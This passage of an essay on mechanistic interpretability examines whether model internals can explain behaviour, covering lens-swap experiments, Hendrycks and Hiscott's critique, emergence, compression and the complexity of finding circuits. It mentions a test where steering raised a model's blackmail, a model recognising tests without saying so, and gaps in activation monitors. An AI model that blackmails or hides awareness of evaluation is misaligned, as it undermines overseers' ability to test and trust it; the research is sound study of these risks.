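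Labels for directions can also fail to predict behavior. In the blackmail test, a moderate amount of the anger direction made blackmail more common, but a large amount made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Someone who knew only that the direction meant "anger" would probably not have predicted the amount at which the model would switch from blackmail to disclosure. Chen and colleagues found that they could use persona vectors to predict, from the activations at the end of a prompt, how strongly the answer would show a trait. The predictions worked mostly by distinguishing obviously different prompts, such as those telling the model to be evil and those telling it to be helpful. They were much weaker among prompts of the same kind, where a monitor would be most useful.

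The failure that Gurnee and colleagues studied most carefully involved a correct label. They gave Sonnet 4.5 Spanish passages with four kinds of task. The lens showed "Spanish" in all four, and each time they swapped it for "French".

| Task | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|
| Name the language | "Spanish" becomes "French" |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez becomes Victor Hugo |
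| Continue the passage | None: the model continues in Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | None: the model still notices a French sentence |

The results were similar across eight passages in different languages. According to Hugging Face's *J-Space*, the model has two routes for using the same fact, and the swap disrupts only one of them. An observer who saw "Spanish" on the lens and concluded that the model was using it to write Spanish would have been wrong.

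A similar experiment tested how the model handled the length of a line of text. When it had to continue a passage with lines of the right length, no numbers appeared on the lens, and swapping numbers didn't change where it ended the line. When asked for the length, it answered 46, and replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65. So the absence of a concept from the J-space doesn't show that the model isn't using the information, which seriously limits the lens as a way to prove that a model has no harmful plan.

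Gurnee and colleagues propose that reporting and flexible reasoning depend on the J-space and automatic processing doesn't, a rule that would make these cases predictable. But they add that it isn't always obvious in advance which tasks a model handles automatically, and suggest that "automatic" could just mean "independent of the J-space". The rule would then be true by definition and couldn't be used to predict whether a new task depends on the J-space. To make predictions, researchers would need another way to tell which tasks are automatic, perhaps by finding which circuits read "Spanish" from the J-space and which get the same information elsewhere.

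## Does complexity rule out a bottom-up account?

Some critics think that tracing behaviour to circuits is a mistake from the start, because language models are the wrong kind of system for it. Dan Hendrycks, one of the researchers who introduced representation engineering, and Laura Hiscott made this case in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, May 2025). It has four premises:

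1. Language models are complex systems, and complex systems have emergent properties, which a small number of the same components would not have.
2. An explanation short enough for a person to grasp can't capture a model whose weights fill terabytes.
3. Compressing a model into a short explanation loses the rare cases, which are often the ones that matter for safety.
4. More than a decade of research has produced almost nothing of lasting value.

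Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that people should plan on the assumption that the bottom-up approach will fail, and should start from high-level patterns instead.

### Being made of parts and being explained by them

Hendrycks and Hiscott compare language models to the weather and the human mind. Meteorologists don't follow individual molecules, and few psychologists explain behavior by adding up the contributions of every neuron. In such systems, a huge number of parts affect each other through weak, nonlinear connections, so the effect of changing two parts together can differ from the sum of the effects of changing each one separately.

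In "More Is Different" (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson separated two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that a system is made of its parts, so the whole can't change unless some part does. The other is that the parts explain the whole, so someone who knew them and the laws they obey could work out what the whole would do. Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that anyone could reconstruct the world from those laws.

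One of Anderson's examples was the shape of molecules. An ammonia molecule is a small pyramid that turns inside out about thirty billion times a second, so over time it spends equal time in each orientation. A sugar molecule also has two mirror-image forms, but it is too large to flip, and organisms make only one of them. Which one they make depends on the history of life and could not be deduced from the relevant laws, which are the same for both forms.

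A neural network is made of its parts, since its weights and input determine its output scores. But researchers can know every part of a network and still not understand the system, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

However, Anderson's argument does not rule out linked levels. A chemist who already knows which form of sugar organisms make can explain, in terms of atoms, why an enzyme digests that form and not its mirror image. Similarly, nobody would derive a spreadsheet program from the physics of silicon, but an engineer who has both the program and the hardware can trace the program down to that physics. Interpretability researchers are in a similar position, because they can observe a model's behaviour before they look for the parts responsible.

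The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a different difficulty in a 1974 essay on what he called the special sciences, such as economics and psychology. He used the example of Gresham's law, under which bad money drives good money out of circulation. Money can be coins, banknotes, strings of shells or a signature on a cheque, and these share no property that matters in physics. Each payment is a physical event, but physics has no single category that matches "payment", so no law of physics could simply replace the economic law.

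Similarly, networks that learn modular addition use different frequencies from one another, and the same algorithm can run on different neurons. Fodor's argument is therefore a good reason to keep describing networks in terms of algorithms even after someone has found the neurons. It is a weaker objection to explaining a single network, because the researcher only needs to find how that network runs the algorithm, just as an accountant can trace one payment without a physical definition of money.

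Philosophers who study mechanistic explanation usually take it to cover more than the lowest level. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) describes three activities that biologists combine. Decomposition breaks a function into simpler ones, localisation assigns each of these to a part of the system, and recomposition puts the parts back together to check that they produce the original function. Researchers can then treat each part as a system and repeat the process, which gives a nested set of levels.

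Their main example is the work by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues on how InceptionV1 detects curves. The researchers began with neurons that seemed to respond to curves. To check whether these neurons responded only to particular curved objects, the researchers tested them on artificial images and found that they responded to curves whatever the colour or filling. The researchers then traced the connections back through five layers to the input and found that simple edge detectors combine into detectors for lines and early curves, which combine into the final curve detectors. Finally, one of them set the weights of a new network by hand to follow this account, and the new network responded to images much as the original did.

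That work moved from a function down to its parts and back up. Kästner and Crook also count representation engineering as a kind of mechanistic interpretability, because its researchers also look for organised patterns that support a model's behaviour. Some of the opposition between the two approaches therefore comes from defining "mechanistic" narrowly.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue for starting at the top because models largely keep their behaviour after losing entire network layers. This shows that studying one component in isolation can mislead. But an airliner can also fly with one engine shut down, and engineers still explain its flight in terms of engines and wings.

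### When a higher level needs nothing from below

Emergence can even be the reason a level exists. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that the result of a command such as `c=a+b` doesn't depend on what individual electrons in the chip are doing. It proposes that a level of any system is like software when it is closed in this way, meaning that knowing the lower level doesn't improve predictions about the higher one.

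Let X be the detailed state of a system and Z a summary computed from it. The level that Z describes is closed if

I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

where I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The right side can't be smaller than the left, because anyone who knows X can work out Z. If it is larger, the details contain something useful that the summary has lost.

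A simple model of a gas shows the difference. Two connected chambers hold n molecules. At each step, one molecule, chosen at random, moves to the other chamber with probability q. If z molecules are in the left chamber, that chamber loses one with probability qz/n and gains one with probability q(n − z)/n. With four molecules, three of them on the left, and q = ½, these probabilities are 3/8 and 1/8. They are the same whichever three molecules are on the left, so the count is a closed level.

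Suppose one molecule is too heavy to move. If it is among the three on the left, only two can leave, and the probability that the left side loses one falls from 3/8 to 1/4. If it is on the right, the probability is still 3/8. The count is as accurate a summary as before, but it no longer gives the best prediction on its own.

Rosas and colleagues also found a closed level in a neural network. A Hopfield network, a model of memory, has n neurons that are each on (1) or off (−1), and stores several patterns of activity in its weights. Let pⱼₘ be the value of neuron j in stored pattern m. The similarity between the current state and pattern m is

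zₘ = (1/n) Σⱼ pⱼₘ xⱼ

where xⱼ is the current state of neuron j. With the standard formula for the weights, the total input to neuron j turns out to be

hⱼ = Σₘ pⱼₘ zₘ

The current state affects this input only through the similarities. For example, a network of four neurons might store the patterns (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, −1). The states (1, 1, 1, −1) and (1, 1, −1, 1) differ in two neurons, but each has a similarity of 0.5 to both patterns. In either state the four neurons receive inputs of 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the probabilities of what happens next are the same for both states. In a network with a thousand neurons and five stored patterns, the five similarities would be enough to predict how they will change.

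A self-sufficient level needs emergence in this sense. It is also linked to the level below, since Z is computed from X. Rosas and colleagues prove that a closed level is also closed with respect to interventions, provided that X includes everything relevant. Adjusting the details of X then gives no more control over Z's future than setting Z directly. Hendrycks and Hiscott's premise about emergence may therefore be true without counting against levels.

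It doesn't follow that language models have closed levels. Hopfield networks have one because someone chose a formula for the weights that produces it, and training doesn't use such a formula. The condition is also very strict for a language model. The model's exact activations determine its output scores, so a summary of them meets the condition only if it leaves no uncertainty about whatever it is supposed to predict. The labels researchers give to directions are far from meeting it, as the experiments with Spanish and French showed.

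Some closed levels are also useless. A part of the system that is pure noise passes the test, because the details don't help to predict it either. Rosas and colleagues handle this by comparing the computations at each level and treating noise as the trivial case. A harder problem is that the number of possible summaries grows quickly, from 52 ways to group five states to 115,975 ways to group ten. Rosas and colleagues say it is not straightforward to apply their theory to data from large systems, mainly because the models it requires can become too large to estimate.

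### Can a short explanation capture terabytes?

Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could distil a model's behaviour into less than a kilobyte, about a paragraph. If someone could, they argue, the model itself could probably be much smaller. They quote the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if any simple rules explained how to recognise a pedestrian, people would have solved the problem ages ago.

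Large operating systems are also too big for anyone to hold in mind. Linux has tens of millions of lines of source code. A programmer who wants to save a file has to know a few commands and what they guarantee. Someone who maintains the file system has to know far more about how it arranges data on a disk, but very little about how the computer draws windows on a screen. Each part of the explanation has to be small enough for a person to hold in mind, but the whole can be much larger because nobody needs all of it at once.

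A complex system can be explained piece by piece only if people can study one piece and safely ignore the others. The designers of an operating system put interfaces between its parts for that purpose, but nobody did so for a language model. If a model had such boundaries, its size would matter much less. If each part depended a little on thousands of others, even a modest network could be impossible to explain this way.

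The argument that a short explanation would allow a much smaller model is mistaken, because an explanation can describe how a system works without including everything the system contains. A librarian can explain the shelving system in a paragraph, but the library still needs its books. Similarly, a short account of how a model looks up facts wouldn't contain the facts. Some mechanisms can still be described far more compactly than their parameters. "Curve Circuits" reports that a few English sentences can describe the algorithm implemented by the curve circuit's more than 50,000 parameters.

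Hinton's remark is stronger than the argument about size, because many tasks that networks do well have no known simple rule. But a network can use a rule that nobody had thought of, as the networks that learned modular addition did. It can also combine many rules, each simple enough to state, that no single rule could replace.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a reason to expect that a network can be compressed to some extent. A network that does well on new examples must have found regularities in its training data, and these make a shorter description possible. A network trained on random labels can memorise them but has nothing to generalise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note, though, that a shorter description may not be easier to understand, just as a zip file isn't obviously easier to understand than the original. They therefore state as a conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that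 let networks generalise, and argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed if the conjecture is false. Hendrycks and Hiscott also call it an assumption. The two sides disagree about how likely it is to be true, and the size of the weights doesn't settle that.

### The rare cases

The premise about rare cases is harder to answer. Hendrycks and Hiscott accept that researchers can describe a model's main features briefly, but argue that much of the model's complexity handles cases that no simple rule covers. They also cite the psychologist Bob Rehder, who found that people trying to explain what they learn look for general patterns and may miss the exceptions.

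Daniel Dennett's essay "Real Patterns" (1991) helps to show what a short description loses. Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than listing every item. One of his examples was a picture of black and white bars with varying amounts of noise. Someone can describe such a picture exactly by stating the rule for the bars and then listing the dots that break it. If a share p of the dots break the rule at random, the best possible list needs on average

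H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits for each dot in the picture. For a picture of 900 dots, listing every dot takes 900 bits. The table leaves out the few bits needed to state the rule itself.

| Dots that break the rule | Bits needed to list the exceptions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 50% | 900 |

At 1%, the bars and a list of exceptions give a complete description in less than a tenth of the space, but at 50% the rule saves no space. A compressed description can therefore keep rare cases, and the rarer they are, the less space they take. If a rule about a language model failed once in a million requests, recording the failures would take about 0.00002 bits per request.

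The exceptions are hard to find. If a model fails on one request in a million, random testing would need about three million requests for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure. At a billion requests a day, the same model would fail about a thousand times a day. Some failures also depend on a trigger that random testing would almost never include.

Knowing the mechanism can help with this. Kästner and Crook describe how CLIP, a model that matches images with text, identified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Nobody had expected this from ordinary reliability tests. Researchers looked inside the model and found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistakes easy to explain and predict. Likewise, the averaging algorithm that a sparse model uses to count brackets implied that the model would fail on long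 lists.

Fodor's view of the special sciences fits these examples. He expected the laws of economics or psychology to have exceptions, and thought that physical details would often explain them. A researcher who has linked an algorithm to a circuit knows where to look for such details.

In both examples, however, the failure followed from a mechanism researchers had already found. Their account would miss an exception caused by another part of the model. Until researchers can bound the effect of the unexplained parts, as they have in proofs for very small transformers, they can't turn an explanation of typical behaviour into a guarantee.

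This premise also counts against Hendrycks and Hiscott's own proposal. A direction for honesty reduces a layer's thousands of numbers to a single score, so it discards far more than a circuit does. Researchers can check the score on many examples, but they can check a circuit that way too.

### What the track record shows

Hendrycks and Hiscott go through several methods that raised hopes and then disappointed people:

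- Researchers used feature visualisations, from 2015 onwards, to generate images that strongly activate one neuron. Many of these images are strange and abstract.
- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter for a decision. A 2020 paper found that some of them barely changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values.
- In 2021, researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in the language model BERT. With a different set of sentences, the pattern disappeared.
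- In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months on one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The units they identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.
- Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

Saliency maps don't belong on this list, because they highlight parts of the input without describing any mechanism. The other cases are fair criticisms, and the BERT and Chinchilla results show why researchers need to test an explanation on inputs unlike those they used to develop it.

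It is no longer reasonable to call the returns from mechanistic interpretability "roughly nonexistent", as Hendrycks and Hiscott did in May 2025. Researchers have since linked much of Llama's addition to 28 neurons, traced unusual behaviour in finetuned models to individual neurons, and used descriptions of activations to find cases where Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test without saying so.

None of this amounts to a complete account of a language model, or even of one model's arithmetic. Many of the results most useful for safety came from reading or changing patterns across a whole layer, which is closer to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommended. Teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have also moved effort away from complete reverse engineering. The record up to late 2026 gives some support to Hendrycks and Hiscott's advice about where to put resources, but much less to their claim that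 the bottom-up approach rests on a false assumption, because progress on linking parts to behaviour sped up after they wrote.

### Systems with no shortcut

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, has a more general reason for doubt. He calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to learn its result is to carry out every step. A planet's orbit is reducible, because astronomers can calculate where the planet will be in a thousand years without working through every day in between. In a 2024 essay, Wolfram suggested that training works by finding pieces of complicated computation that happen to fit together, and he compared the result to a wall built from irregular stones instead of bricks. If so, someone could check that a trained network works, but the shortest explanation of why it works might be a list of the pieces and how each one fits.

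A system can have a short description even if there is no shortcut to predicting what it does. Rule 30, one of Wolfram's favourite examples, produces rows of black and white cells. The colour of each cell depends on three cells in the row above, so a table with eight entries describes the whole system. Wolfram conjectures that nobody can find a distant cell's colour much faster than by working through the rows. A network could also have a short algorithm whose results are hard to predict, or it could have no short algorithm, as in the stone wall.

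The networks that learned modular addition, and those whose programs researchers extracted, show that training can produce a network with a simple description. But they were small and had narrow tasks, so a language model as a whole may not have one. Wolfram also holds that irreducible systems always contain pockets where shortcuts exist. If so, researchers would find some clear mechanisms in a model even if most of it had no simple description. That is roughly what they have found so far, but the findings would probably be the same if the rest also had clear mechanisms that current methods were too weak to reveal.

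*The limited upside of interpretability* applies irreducibility to advanced AI systems acting in the world. It argues that the most efficient way to predict what such a system will do in an environment is to run it there, and that studying its circuits is not a reliable alternative. It cites the Human Brain Project as a warning. That project was a $1.6 billion effort to simulate a brain from the bottom up, and many neuroscientists opposed it as premature.

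The essay allows that coarse predictions may still be possible. Ecologists can't predict which tree will fill a particular gap in a forest, but they can roughly predict the mix of species. A reply posted below the essay puts more weight on this point, using the example of AlphaZero, a program that plays chess far better than people. Nobody can predict each of its moves without running it, but someone who knew how it worked could predict that it would win. Knowing the details of a mechanism can therefore support a coarse prediction.

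Rule 150, a cellular automaton that Rosas and colleagues use, gives an exact example. Each cell in a ring becomes 1 if the sum of its own value and its two neighbours' values is odd, and 0 otherwise. The ring 1 0 0 1 1 becomes 0 1 1 0 1. The number of 1s is odd both times, and it will stay odd at every later step, because each cell contributes to exactly three new cells and three times an odd number is odd. Rule 150 has other shortcuts, so it isn't an irreducible system, but the method is general. Someone can prove that a property never changes without predicting anything else about the system.

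For safety, researchers would like to find a property such as "never helps with this kind of attack". Irreducibility alone doesn't rule that out, but it means they can't assume such a property has a short proof, even if it holds.

### How hard is it to find a circuit?

Even if a small circuit can explain a network, finding that circuit may take too long. A network of 100 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, and a computer testing a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham asked whether any method could avoid this kind of search. They studied multilayer perceptrons, which are simpler than transformers because they have no attention.

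One task is to find the smallest set of neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on a given input. Adolfi and colleagues proved that many tasks of this kind are at least as hard as well-known problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. They rely on two different assumptions to conclude that no efficient method exists for these tasks.

| Result | What it says | Assumption needed |
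|---|---|---|
| Intractability | No method's running time is limited by a fixed power of the network's size | P ≠ NP |
| Fixed-parameter intractability | The task stays hard even if certain features, such as the size of the circuit, are small | FPT ≠ W[1] |

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time limited by a fixed power of the input's size, and NP is the class whose proposed solutions it can check that quickly. Most experts believe the two classes differ, but no one has proved whether they do.

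The assumption about W[1] concerns small circuits in large networks. A network with 10,000 neurons has about 3 × 10³³ possible circuits of ten neurons, so trying them all is impractical. A fixed-parameter method would take time f(k) × nᶜ, where k is the size of the circuit, n is the size of the network and c doesn't depend on k. Even if f grew very fast, the method might still be practical on large networks when k is small. If FPT ≠ W[1], no such method exists for the tasks in the second row.

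Neither row depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption that OpenAI's AI refuted in October 2026. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values for the variables satisfies a logical formula made of three-part clauses. It stated that, for some fixed c > 0, every method takes at least 2ᶜⁿ time, where n is the number of variables. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that the new algorithm is faster than this for large enough n, and lists results that the refutation leaves unsupported, including a limit on how fast small groups of fully connected points can be found in a graph. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation.

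The refutation doesn't affect the assumption that P ≠ NP, because the new algorithms still take longer than any fixed power of n. It does remove one argument for assuming that FPT ≠ W[1], because the hypothesis implied that the two classes differ, but it doesn't show that they are the same.

It also shows that we may learn little from such results about inputs of practical size. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store such a formula, so although the algorithm breaks a famous limit, it doesn't help anyone solve an actual 3-SAT problem faster.

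Hardness proofs can be equally misleading in the other direction, because they concern the worst case. To prove that finding circuits is hard, a theorist shows how to build a network in which finding the circuit would solve some other hard problem. Training may never produce a network like that. Engineers routinely solve 3-SAT problems with thousands of variables when checking chip designs, because those formulas have structure that a program can exploit. Trained networks may also have structure that makes their circuits easier to find.

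Adolfi and colleagues consider this possibility but also discuss evidence against it. Tests on planted circuits are another reason for caution. Even in those tiny networks, the graph neural network typically found fewer than half of the real connections, though that could reflect the weakness of one method more than the difficulty of the task.

Researchers can also look for a circuit that isn't necessarily the smallest. Adolfi and colleagues show that a quasi-minimal circuit, which gives the right output and contains at least one neuron it can't do without, can be found efficiently. The full network gives the right output, and the empty one usually doesn't. So if neurons are removed one at a time in a fixed order, at some point removing a single neuron must turn a right output into a wrong one. A researcher can find such a point by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 tests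 for a million neurons. The circuit just before that point is quasi-minimal, though it may still contain many neurons that do nothing useful.

A bottom-up account doesn't strictly need the smallest circuits, only circuits without so much irrelevant material that nobody can understand them. An engineer can still understand an adder that has a few more gates than necessary. Researchers are also looking for methods that give guarantees about the circuits they find, which is the subject of *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026).

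Top-down approaches face computational hardness too. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that, for networks with ReLU neurons, checking even simple properties of the outputs over a range of inputs is NP-complete. Anyone who wants to show that a model never does something faces this difficulty, whether or not they look for circuits. A good explanation may shorten the proof for a particular network, but no method can check these properties efficiently for every network unless P = NP.
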